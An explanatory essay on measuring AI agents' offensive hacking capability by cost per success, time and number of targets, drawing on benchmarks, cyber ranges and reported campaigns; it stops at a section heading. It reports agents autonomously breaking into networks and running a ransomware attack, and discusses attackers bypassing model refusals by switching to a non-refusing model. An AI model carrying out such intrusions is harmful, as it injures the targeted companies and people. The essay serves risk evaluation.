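# Measuring the cost, speed and scale of AI cyberattacks

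## What is measured, and the terms it needs

AI agents can now find flaws in software, write code that exploits them, and break into test networks without human help. Governments, AI companies and independent testers mostly measure this ability by how often an agent succeeds. They less often measure what a success costs, how long it takes, or how many targets an attacker could go after at once.

The omission matters most when success is rare. Suppose an agent solves a hacking task in 1 attempt out of 100, and each attempt costs $1. A success then costs about $100 on average, which many criminals can afford, even though a 1% success rate looks like failure. The example comes from *When Success Rates Mislead*, an essay by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking skill. In a real test by Irregular, a leading model solved a challenge about a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of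 attempts at $3.81 each, or $224 per success.

### How an agent works, and why the bill grows

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line. On a hacking task, the testers give it a goal and a computer to work from. The model writes a command, the surrounding software executes it and sends back the output, and the model uses the output to write the next command. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first prompt until the agent succeeds, gives up or hits a limit that the testers set.

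Models read and write text in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and providers charge by the token. The model keeps no memory from one round to the next, so the software sends it the whole history of the run every time. The total number of tokens read therefore grows much faster than the number of rounds. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the agent has read 2.55 million tokens after 50 rounds and about four times as many, 10.1 million, after 100.

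Providers reduce the cost of re-reading by steeply discounting text that the model has already processed, and agent software can replace a long history with a summary, but re-reading still costs the most. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs on programming tasks. Re-read history was the largest cost in every phase, even though a token of new output costs far more than a token of re-read history.

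They also found that the cost of a run is hard to predict. They had eight models attempt 500 programming problems four times each. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Models also used more tokens on problems that all of them failed than on problems that all of them solved, probably because they don't reliably stop when they should. These were coding tasks, so I wouldn't apply the exact ratios to hacking, although agents work in the same loop there.

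### The stages of an attack

An intrusion usually starts with a flaw, which is a mistake in software or its setup that lets an outsider do something the system should forbid. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about. An N-day is a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on many systems. N-days are generally cheaper to use because someone else has already found them.

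An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to perform some forbidden action, such as running commands on another company's server. With a working exploit or a stolen password, the attacker gets into a first machine. That machine rarely holds what the attacker wants, so the next stage is to move through the network, collecting passwords and permissions. The attacker can copy the data, demand a ransom or divert a payment only after this stage.

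Most published figures cover only one or two of these stages, so they don't give the cost of a whole attack. The cost of a single stage can still matter a lot. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that an agent can change the economics of an attack without carrying out all of it, because a few steps, such as finding flaws and writing exploits, have always needed scarce experts. A company with 50 employees has been fairly safe from expert intruders mainly because their time was better spent elsewhere. If agents make the expert steps cheap, the company loses that protection, even if a human still directs the operation.

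### Three kinds of test

Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking competitions. The organizers hide a short string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program or website, and whoever recovers it solves the puzzle. Cybench, a widely used set, has 39 puzzles from four competitions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) gave agents a command line and a Python interpreter in an isolated environment, allowed three guesses at each flag, and ran every puzzle three times, for 117 runs per model. These puzzles are cheap to run and easy to score, but they are small and self-contained, and each is designed to have a solution.

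Benchmarks of real flaws use software that people actually run. One of them, CyberGym, gives the agent an entire software project, with no labels marking the vulnerable functions, and requires it to produce an input that triggers the flaw (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*). People had already found CyberGym's flaws. FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current software and hardware, goes further by requiring the agent to discover a zero-day in some challenges. None of its flaws were planted. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges, against 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found new flaws in a widely deployed database system and in a common browser's JavaScript engine.

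A cyber range is a simulated network used to test whether an agent can carry out the stages of an attack in sequence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has built several. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a small, weakly defended company network, and the designers laid out a 32-step route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no route built in by its designers. The agent starts without a login and has to take administrative control of the part of the network that holds the fictional company's research.

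Even this range is easier than a well-run real network in some ways. According to AISI, automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was watching or responding, and a misconfigured router gave the agents a better starting position than intended (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

### Success rate and pass@k

The success rate is the share of runs that reach the goal. It depends on the whole setup as well as on the model's skill. When Kassianik and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5 on Cybench, it scored 0% because it refused in all 117 runs, so the score doesn't show whether it could have solved the puzzles. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so its results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

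Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs. If every run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the agent that succeeds once in 100 runs, pass@1 is 1%, pass@100 is 63% and pass@300 is 95%. A success costs $100 on average, but an attacker with a budget of exactly $100 has a 37% chance of getting no successes.

This calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, uses it for the chance that at least one of many attacks gets through, but notes that today's mass attacks don't fit it. A worm repeats one technique, so its attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. An agent varies its approach from run to run, so repeated attempts can improve its chance of success. How much it varies is an empirical question, and an agent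 that makes the same wrong assumption every time gains little from a hundredth try.

Averaging over many tasks causes a related problem. Imagine a benchmark of 100 tasks on which an agent always solves one and never solves the other 99. Its success rate is 1%, the same as in the opening example, but spending more on repeated attempts will never solve a second task. To tell these cases apart, you need the results for each task, or at least the number of tasks the agent solved at least once. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on ten long attack scenarios and solved nine of them at least once.

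### Cost, clock time and number of targets

Another weakness of success rates is that they stop at 100%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 the best models were doing so well on the institute's suite of short, self-contained tasks that it could only get a usable measurement by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Zero Energy was supposed to stay difficult for longer, but Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The two models have the same success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

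The same thing happens at solve rates well below 100%. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight model DeepSeek v4 Flash (whose files anyone can download) both solved 76% of the puzzles when DeepSeek had a tighter spending limit. Opus cost $3.18 per solved puzzle and DeepSeek cost $1.03.

These gaps are small next to what is possible. Take two invented agents that attack the same kind of target, one target at a time, around the clock:

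| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Cost of a run | $2 | $200 |
| Length of a run | 15 minutes | 25 hours |
| Targets attempted per day | 96 | 0.96 |

Both agents cost their owner $192 a day. On average, A breaks into 48 targets a day, and B into roughly one every two days. The difference in clock time also matters, because a defender who needs 24 hours to detect and remove an intruder will stop B an hour before it finishes, but will remove A almost a day after it has finished.

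The three quantities don't necessarily change together, so each has to be measured separately. For example, B's owner could attempt as many targets per day as A does by running 100 copies at once, but that would cost $19,200 a day, and each break-in would still take 25 hours.

### When an attack is worth making

An attacker who is in it for the money faces a simple condition. With p for the probability of success, G for the gain from a success and C for the cost of an attempt, an attack is worth making if

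p × G > C

If an attack costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time, each success must bring in more than $100 on average for the attacker to profit. Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* sets out this constraint. It averages the gain over all attacks, including failures, and counts the cost of finding suitable victims and turning access into money, which is often the hard part. An agent's token bill is therefore only part of the cost per attempt, C.

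Attackers also pay some costs once per exploit rather than once per victim. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. This explains why criminals have mostly ignored obscure software. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times cheaper. If agents reduce the development cost enough, the obscure program becomes worth attacking too, even if the profit per victim stays the same.

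How much this matters depends on who is attacking. Criminals who target many companies don't care which of 10,000 they get into, and a failed attempt usually loses them little beyond what they spent on it, so they can accept a low success rate if the runs are cheap. The pool of people who could try this is also growing. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that publicly available models had put complex offensive tasks within reach of anyone who can install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other attackers want disruption, secrets or attention, so for them G isn't an amount of money.

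States and the groups that work for them may want to break into only one particular network. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, permanently close off the route or cause a diplomatic dispute. Such an attacker might reasonably prefer an agent that succeeds nine times in ten at $10,000 a run to one that succeeds once in a hundred at $1 a run.

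## Choosing a measure that fits the attacker

A criminal who can try thousands of companies needs to know the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs, including failed ones, divided by the number of successful runs. Irregular proposes that testers report it alongside the success rate, and calculates it for two challenges. In the cryptographic challenge described earlier, a 1.7% success rate meant about 59 runs, or $224, per success. In the other challenge, the agent had to exploit an N-day and move from one machine to another. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs, and each run cost $40.18, so the expected cost per success was $965.

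The two measures rank these challenges in opposite orders. The agent succeeded more than twice as often on the network challenge, but each success there cost over four times as much. Part of the reason is that Irregular allowed up to 1,000 rounds per run on the network challenge, compared with 100 on the cryptographic one. Failed runs often continue to the limit, whereas a run ends as soon as the agent succeeds. Successful runs of the network challenge cost $7.15 on average, so failed runs account for more than 99% of the $965.

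Irregular concludes that a challenge is practically solved once attackers can afford the cost of a success, however low the success rate. This is true for an attacker who has many targets, can try again, and loses little by failing, because money is then the main remaining barrier. Each of these conditions holds for only some attackers.

### Many targets

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* separates attacks by how much each extra victim costs the attacker. In a scalable attack, such as spam, the cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked. In a targeted attack, every victim takes effort. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are worth much more than average. Such victims are rare, as fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to weaken this trade-off by letting attackers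 tailor attacks to many individual victims. An agent still costs money for every target, but that may be a few dollars instead of a week of an expert's time.

A campaign in autumn 2026 closely fits the premise. A Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026) reports that the agents tried over 1,200 sites, mostly online shops, and that each break-in cost about $50. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports that researchers estimated the total cost at about $5,000. The agents therefore got into roughly one site in 12, at a cost of about $4 per site tried.

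That $50 includes the money spent on sites where the agents found no way in. Irregular's $224 includes no spending on systems without a flaw, because every run targeted a system that had one. If only one real system in 50 had the flaw, and the attacker couldn't tell which, a single run against each system would cost about $11,200 per success. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyzes the same problem for fraud. Attacks on people who will never pay still cost money, so as good victims become rarer, the share of those victims that a fraudster can profitably attack falls sharply. A long list of targets is useful only if enough of them are vulnerable or the attacker can cheaply identify the ones that are.

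### Trying again, and what a failure costs

Irregular points out that a failed cyberattack can leave the target unchanged and the way in still open. Defenders struggle to identify who attacked them and must separate real threats from harmless traffic and failed attempts. Zhuo and colleagues argue that failures don't meaningfully limit an attacker trying to maximize total profit across many victims. Carlini and colleagues write that if 10% of attempted exploits fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

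Both arguments assume that a failed attack loses the attacker only the income from that target, which is about right for a mass attacker. A security researcher spent a couple of weeks watching the campaign that Reuters described, and the hacker still got into more than 100 companies' sites. But Zhuo and colleagues also say that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, and Irregular's figures don't support that for harder attacks. At $40.18 a run, trying 1,000 targets costs more than $40,000, which is profitable only if the average victim brings in more than $965.

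Irregular accepts that an attacker who wants one particular network may not get another try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has probability d of ending the operation for good. With unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

In the network challenge, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 4.16%. If failures never end the operation, the attacker eventually succeeds. If 10% of failures end it, the chance of eventual success is 30%, and if half do, it is 8%. No budget can raise these chances, because the attacker runs out of attempts before running out of money. Yet the expected cost per success is $965 in all three cases, since each attempt costs the same and is equally likely to work.

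This attacker should use pass@k, with k set to the few tries they can expect to get. At a 4.16% success rate per run, three independent tries give a 12% chance of at least one success. The same limit makes the earlier example's $10,000 agent, which succeeds nine times in ten, a better choice than the $1 agent, which succeeds once in 100 runs. The cheaper agent costs less than a hundredth as much per success, but it has only a 3% chance of succeeding within three tries, compared with 99.9% for the expensive one.

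Lohn also models each attempt as a separate chance of detection and finds that a few more layers of defense can offset an exponential increase in the number of attempts.

Criminals and states can each run wide-net or single-target attacks. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against about thirty organizations at once. A group satisfied with getting into any five of the thirty could tolerate failures that would ruin an operation against one ministry.

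### Is money the last barrier?

Even an attacker with many targets and nothing to fear from failure may be unable to buy success, for example because some models refuse the work. In the Cybench tests by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs and solved the puzzle in the other 11, a success rate of 9.4%. Because a refusal costs almost nothing, Sol had the lowest cost per solved puzzle in the comparison, at $0.42. Paying for more runs at that rate wouldn't solve the remaining puzzles, because most of those runs would end in refusals too. An attacker could switch to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which refused nothing and solved 86% of the puzzles at $1.45 each. Refusals therefore made these puzzles more expensive to solve but didn't stop an attacker from solving most of them.

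A shortage of people is harder to get around. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters", a job that still takes a person's attention. Collecting the money takes more attention. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*, citing Reuters, describes a US company that contacted its attackers to give in to their demands. The attackers replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity, so cheaper break-ins would only have added to their backlog.

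### Which tasks can an attacker buy with tokens?

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that a state or criminal group would soon be limited more by its supply of tokens than by the number of hackers it employs. Heelan had just run an experiment in which agents wrote more than 40 exploits for a flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter.

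According to this argument, a task becomes limited by tokens if an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check it quickly, accurately and automatically. Searching without help requires a suitable environment, the right tools, and enough skill that using more tokens lets the agent explore more possibilities. If a person has to inspect every candidate solution, that person's time becomes the limit.

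Exploit writing meets both conditions. The tools are well understood, and a test only has to check whether the forbidden action happened. Heelan's interpreter, for example, had no normal means of opening a network connection, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, another essay, describes finding and exploiting flaws as search problems that suit language models unusually well. Heelan cautioned that the interpreters in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as the one in the experiment. Hacktron, a security company, has since described a model writing a full exploit chain for Chrome's interpreter.

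Heelan's third condition is that the agent can search offline. Someone writing an exploit can install the target software on their own computer, crash it thousands of times without anyone noticing, and take only the finished exploit to the victim. An intruder usually has no copy of the victim's internal network to practice on. The agent has to learn the layout while it is inside, and one wrong command can set off an alarm that leads defenders to throw it out, ending the search. Heelan lists four tasks where the agent can't search offline: breaking in with an exploit, moving between machines, keeping access, and copying out data. Heelan concedes that the experiment reveals less about these tasks, because they don't simply depend on using more tokens to search more widely.

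Heelan's suggested early sign of progress on them was companies selling agents to run live business systems, where a wrong command can also do permanent damage, such as deleting a database. More direct evidence has appeared since. *AI agent reportedly carried out an entire ransomware attack on its own* (Pal, 2026) describes an agent that adapted when steps failed and needed minimal human help. Together with AISI's Zero Energy results, this shows that agents can do this kind of work. It is much less clear how often they would get caught, because AISI's range had no security team and a single reported attack doesn't show how many others failed.

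Heelan's third condition implies that a single attack can need two measures. Expected cost per success suits the stage in which the attacker prepares an exploit offline, and the chance of success within a few tries suits the stages inside the victim's network. Irregular's $965 figure covers both kinds of stage, because the network challenge includes moving between machines. Paying for 24 attempts makes sense if they are spread over 24 companies, but few defenders would let the same intruder fail 23 times. The $224 figure may apply better to real attacks, since an attacker can often work on a cryptographic flaw offline.

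### Where the money goes in an attack

A cheaper exploit matters more when the exploit made up a larger share of the attack's total cost. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) set out a method for finding the attack stages where AI would remove the most cost. They argue that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is that it could drastically cut the cost of stages that used to require a lot of time, money or skill.

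The method starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, modelled on the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers the most. Testers then design evaluations for those stages and combine the results into a score for how much cost a model could remove. Besides measuring success rates, the evaluations should compare the agent's time with that of a person without AI, estimate how much skill the user still needs, and check whether the agent can repeat the task on many targets.

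To check their bottlenecks, they asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI, among them Stuxnet, WannaCry and the 2017 Equifax breach. The experts estimated the working days and direct expenses for each stage, and the researchers converted the days to dollars using a salary of $500,000. The average shares were:

| Stage | What the attacker does | Share of the cost |
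| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the exploit and malicious software | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw | 10% |
| Installation | Sets up a lasting foothold | 3% |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines remotely | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or does damage | 18% |

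Weaponization is the most expensive stage and the one that best meets Heelan's conditions. But if AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, the average attack would still cost 64% as much as before. If reconnaissance were also free, it would cost 45% as much. To cut the total by 90%, AI would also have to take over most of the remaining stages, including work inside live networks. These percentages understate the change for a group with no exploit writers, which might not have been able to afford the attack at all without AI.

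These shares are rough. Rodriguez and colleagues chose attacks with exceptionally high impact, so the results may not apply to a cheap campaign against online shops. A single case can also change an average substantially. Without the SolarWinds attack, the share for actions on objectives falls from 18% to 11%. The framework is about cost, but its first trial reported only how often the model succeeded. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date, solved 11 of 50 challenges, with a limit of 30 commands on each. To measure cost, testers would need to record spending and human effort at every stage.

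### Matching the measure to the attacker

Ransomware groups fall between attackers who cast a wide net and those who pursue a single target. They can choose among many companies, but each extortion takes a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assumes a group of ten people that makes 200 attacks a year, succeeds in 6.4% of them, and collects about $165,000 each time. The group therefore earns about $10,600 per attempt, so it matters little whether the AI agent costs $4 or $40 per attempt. The members' time is scarcer, since the group makes only 20 attacks a year per member. The measure that fits this group is the cost per paid ransom, including the hours spent on the intrusion and the negotiation.

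An exploit developer may need only one working exploit, and failed attempts on their own computer cost them only money. A low success rate in short runs can therefore understate what they could achieve. As Heelan's challenges got harder, the agents needed more tokens but kept finding solutions until the budget became the limit.

| Attacker | Measure that informs most | Measure that misleads |
| --- | --- | --- |
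| Mass criminal | Expected cost per success, including money spent on targets with no usable flaw | Success rate per run, because 1% can be profitable |
| Ransomware group | Full cost per paid ransom, including people's time | Token cost per break-in, because most of the work may come afterwards |
| Exploit developer | Expected cost per working exploit, measured with a large budget | Success rate in short runs, because more tokens may solve the task |
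| State after one target | Chance of success within the few tries it can risk | Expected cost per success, because it assumes the state can keep trying |

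## Calculating the expected cost per success

The expected cost per success is the mean cost of a run divided by the success rate. The division is easy, but it is harder to decide what to include in the cost and to make enough runs, on similar enough tasks, to get a meaningful success rate.

### What to include in the cost

Tokens usually come first, and providers charge different prices for different kinds. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) writes the cost of a single call to the model as

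C = p_r × R + p_w × W + p_u × U + p_o × O

R is the number of tokens the model re-reads from a cache, the provider's stored copy of earlier text. W is the number of new input tokens the provider adds to the cache, U is the number of new input tokens it doesn't store, and O is the number of output tokens. Each p is the price per token of that kind. Adding up the costs of all the calls gives the token cost of the run.

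Storing text in a cache costs extra, but it saves money if the text is reused even once. In 2025, Anthropic charged 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the normal price to re-read it. Sending the same text twice within five minutes therefore cost 1.35 times the normal price of sending it once, compared with 2 times without a cache.

Output includes reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Customers can't see these tokens but pay for them as output, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which a 300-token answer takes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and the customer pays for about 3,300 tokens. The reported output total already includes the reasoning tokens, and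 the input total already includes the cached ones, according to the post, so a tester who adds all four numbers counts some tokens twice.

Some tools charge by the request. In the defensive half of their study, Kassianik and colleagues let agents search the web for half a cent per request and buy a domain name's ownership history for $1.29. The agent also needs a computer to work on, and the cost of that computer matters more when a run lasts many hours. A tester who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware has no token bill, so they must divide the hardware's cost among the runs.

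Human time can cost more than all of this. At the $500,000 salary that Rodriguez and colleagues assumed for an offensive security expert, one minute of work costs about $4, slightly more than a run of Irregular's cryptographic challenge. Some of that work, such as setting up the agent, happens only once. If one-off costs total F and the attacker succeeds S times, those costs add F/S to the cost of each success. A week of one-off work by the expert costs about $9,600, which adds $96 per success for an attacker who succeeds 100 times and $0.96 for one who succeeds 10,000 times.

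Published figures usually cover little besides tokens, so they understate what each success cost the tester. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) counts only input and output tokens in its main results, and lists checking, waiting, retries and tool fees among its omissions. Kassianik and colleagues include paid search tools but exclude servers, storage and analysts' time. BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 bug bounties in 25 real systems, reports each agent's token cost, but the figures for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are estimates.

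### Why token counts belong next to the dollars

Dollar figures go out of date when providers change their prices. In *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026), a standard agent used an average of 2.69 million tokens per task. The table shows what those tokens would cost at the rates for three Anthropic models released between June and November 2026, excluding any surcharge for storing text.

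| Kind of token | Number per task | Fable 5 (June) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 48,700 | $0.49 | $0.49 | $0.39 |
| Re-read input | 2,600,000 | $2.60 | $0.65 | $0.52 |
| Visible output | 12,400 | $0.62 | $0.62 | $0.50 |
| Reasoning | 25,380 | $1.27 | $1.27 | $1.02 |
| Total | 2.69 million | $4.98 | $3.03 | $2.42 |

The agent does the same work in every column, but the cost falls by just over half in five months. Most of the drop came in September, when Anthropic cut the price of re-reading text by 75% and left its base prices unchanged (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The rest came in November, when Anthropic lowered its other prices too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million re-read tokens.

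The total token count isn't enough to redo this calculation. Multiplying the agent's 2.69 million tokens by November's input price gives $21.50, about nine times the correct figure. Re-read text makes up 97% of the tokens, but only 52% of the cost at June's prices and 21% at November's. At November's prices, reasoning is the largest cost. Bai and colleagues found that re-read text cost the most for a 2025 model, but that may not hold for an agent that reasons this much at current prices.

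Token totals are also a poor guide to how much computing an agent needed. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) reports that 2.85 billion of the 2.96 billion tokens in a set of automated research runs were re-reads. It warns that re-reads inflate the total without a comparable increase in computing.

Irregular suggests publishing token counts with the dollar costs, because a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. For the counts to be useful, they need to be split by type of token, and readers need the name of the model, the date and the prices. Readers also need to know the speed and location of processing, since both can change the price. Anthropic charges twice as much for a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times faster, and 10% more to keep the processing in the United States.

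Testers have to get these counts from completed runs, because models are bad at predicting them. When Bai and colleagues asked eight models to estimate their own token use before starting a task, the estimates correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. All eight tended to underestimate.

### From cost per run to cost per success

Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and let N be the average number of runs needed to get one success. The attacker always has to make at least one run. With probability 1 − p that run fails, and the attacker is back at the start with another N runs to expect. Therefore

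N = 1 + (1 − p) × N

which gives N = 1/p. If the mean cost of a run is c, then

expected cost per success = c / p

Failed runs often cost more than successful ones, but the formula still works because c is the mean cost over both kinds of run. The $224 for Irregular's cryptographic challenge, for example, covers an average of 57.8 failures at about $3.83 each and one success at $2.87.

Readers need the mean cost of all runs, because using the cost of a successful run for c would give the wrong expected cost per success. It would give $169 instead of $224 here, and $172 instead of $965 in Irregular's network challenge. Irregular mentions two reports on new models that included costs. Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the mean cost of all trials and of successful trials on CyberGym, and OpenAI's update on GPT-5.2 gave the cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

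The pass@k formula shows how much an unlucky attacker might have to pay. In the cryptographic challenge, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within 41 runs, which cost about $156, and a 95% chance within 175 runs, which cost about $667. When the success rate is low, the budget needed for a 95% chance of success is about three times the expected cost.

Erol and colleagues use the same ratio for language models in general and call it the cost-of-pass. They calculate it separately for each model on each problem. The tester runs the model several times with the same prompt and settings, then divides the average cost per attempt by the share of attempts that were correct. If the model never gets the right answer, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

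### The cheapest way to get a task done

An attacker who wants a working exploit doesn't care which model writes it, or whether a person does. Erol and colleagues define the frontier cost-of-pass of a problem as the lowest cost of solving it with any available model or a human expert:

frontier cost-of-pass = min(cost-of-pass of the cheapest model, cost of the expert)

The estimated cost of an expert is an hourly wage multiplied by the time needed. For a problem from the AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the expert is a tutor who charges up to $100 an hour and takes 12 minutes, so the cost is up to $20. The expert is assumed to always get the answer right, so including one gives every problem a finite price, even if no model can solve it.

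The frontier reflects an attacker's choices better than a ranking of models by success rate, because a weaker model may be the cheapest way to do an easy task. It also shows whether a new model has lowered the cost of any task. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* made a simpler comparison of cost and success between two models. On one set of attack scenarios, GPT-5.5 solved more challenges than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success.

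However, comparing models only by cost per success can favor a useless one. Erol and colleagues instructed a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to guess at random on a set of multiple-choice science questions. It appeared to cost $0.0002 per problem, compared with $8.07 for the best model that wasn't told to guess. Random guessing won't recover a hidden flag, but it could look very cheap on a test that only requires saying whether a piece of code is vulnerable. In real use, somebody would have to check which answers were right.

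### How certain the figure is

The cost per success can be very uncertain when there have been few successes. Irregular reports a success rate of 4.16% for its network challenge without giving the number of runs. That rate could come from 1 success in 24 runs or 5 in 120.

A simple way to get an interval for the cost per success is to divide the mean cost of a run by each end of the interval for the success rate. With 1 success in 24 runs, the exact 95% interval for the success rate is 0.1% to 21%, so the cost per success could be from $190 to about $38,000. With 5 successes in 120 runs, the interval is 1.4% to 9.5%, which gives a cost of $425 to about $2,900. The best estimate is $965 in both cases, but only the second range is narrow enough to be of much use in judging who could afford the attack.

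This method treats the mean cost of a run as exactly known. If there are plenty of successes, bootstrapping is better because it also allows for uncertainty in the cost. The tester draws a random sample of the recorded runs, the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed, and divides the sample's total cost by its number of successes. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each run's cost and outcome have to be sampled together, because failed runs tend to cost more.

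Bootstrapping breaks down when successes are rare. With 1 success in 24 runs, about 36% of the bootstrap samples contain no success, so the upper end of the interval is infinite. A bootstrap interval can also exclude the estimate itself. Erol and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-8B costs $18.58 per problem on the science questions, but their interval runs from $23.11 to $28.09.

The likely cause is the small number of attempts, only eight per problem. If the model solved a problem once in eight attempts, there is a 34% chance that a new sample of eight contains no success. The calculation then treats the problem as unsolvable and adds $58 for an expert, which pushes the interval upward. More attempts per problem would reduce this effect.

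### When every run fails

If n runs have all failed, nobody can calculate a cost per success, but the tester can still put a lower limit on it. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below 3/n, and that the expected cost per success is above

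c / (3/n) = (n × c) / 3

The total spend is n × c, so the lower limit is a third of that. The approximation is good when there are more than about 30 runs. With fewer runs, the exact limit is somewhat higher.

Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent on a task before giving up, including the cost of tools and human help. It compares a complex task that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens with one that the testers abandoned after $2. If each sum paid for many runs, the rule of three gives lower limits on the expected cost per success of about $3,300 and 67 cents. Both tasks would appear as 0% in a table of success rates, but the second result rules out almost no attackers, because nearly all of them can afford more than 67 cents.

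The limit applies only to the same model and agent with the same budget cap, since longer runs might succeed where many short ones failed. It is also of little use when a model refuses to try. Claude Fable 5's 117 refusals on Cybench cost $1.64 in total, which implies a lower limit of only 55 cents per success.

### Why pooling tasks misleads

The formula applies to a single task. For a whole benchmark, testers often divide the total cost by the total successes. Suppose an agent always solves five tasks out of ten and never solves the other five, and every run costs $1. The pooled cost per success is $2, even though a success costs $1 on each of the five solvable tasks and no amount of spending would produce one on the rest. The $2 figure is still right for an attacker who faces the same mix of targets and can't tell which ones are solvable.

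Pooling can also mislead when every task is solvable. Suppose the agent solves one task in 90% of runs and another in 1%, again at $1 a run. The cost per success is $1.11 for the easy task and $100 for the hard one. With equal numbers of runs on each, the pooled cost per success is about $2.20, because nearly all the successes come from the easy task.

Erol and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on AIME problems. About 14.6% of its attempts were correct, at about one cent per attempt, so the pooled cost was about 7 cents per correct answer. When they priced each problem separately, and charged $20 for an expert wherever GPT-4o had never succeeded, the average was $14.01 per problem, about 200 times as much. That average is almost exactly 70% of $20, which suggests that GPT-4o failed all eight attempts at about 21 of the 30 problems.

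Most of the $14.01 is therefore the expert's fee. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian wages, the fee fell to $4.55 and GPT-4o's average fell to $3.20, although the model's results were the same. An expert's price is harder to determine for hacking tasks, so it would be clearer to publish the cost per success for each solved task and the amount spent on each unsolved one.

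### What Kassianik and colleagues' figures show

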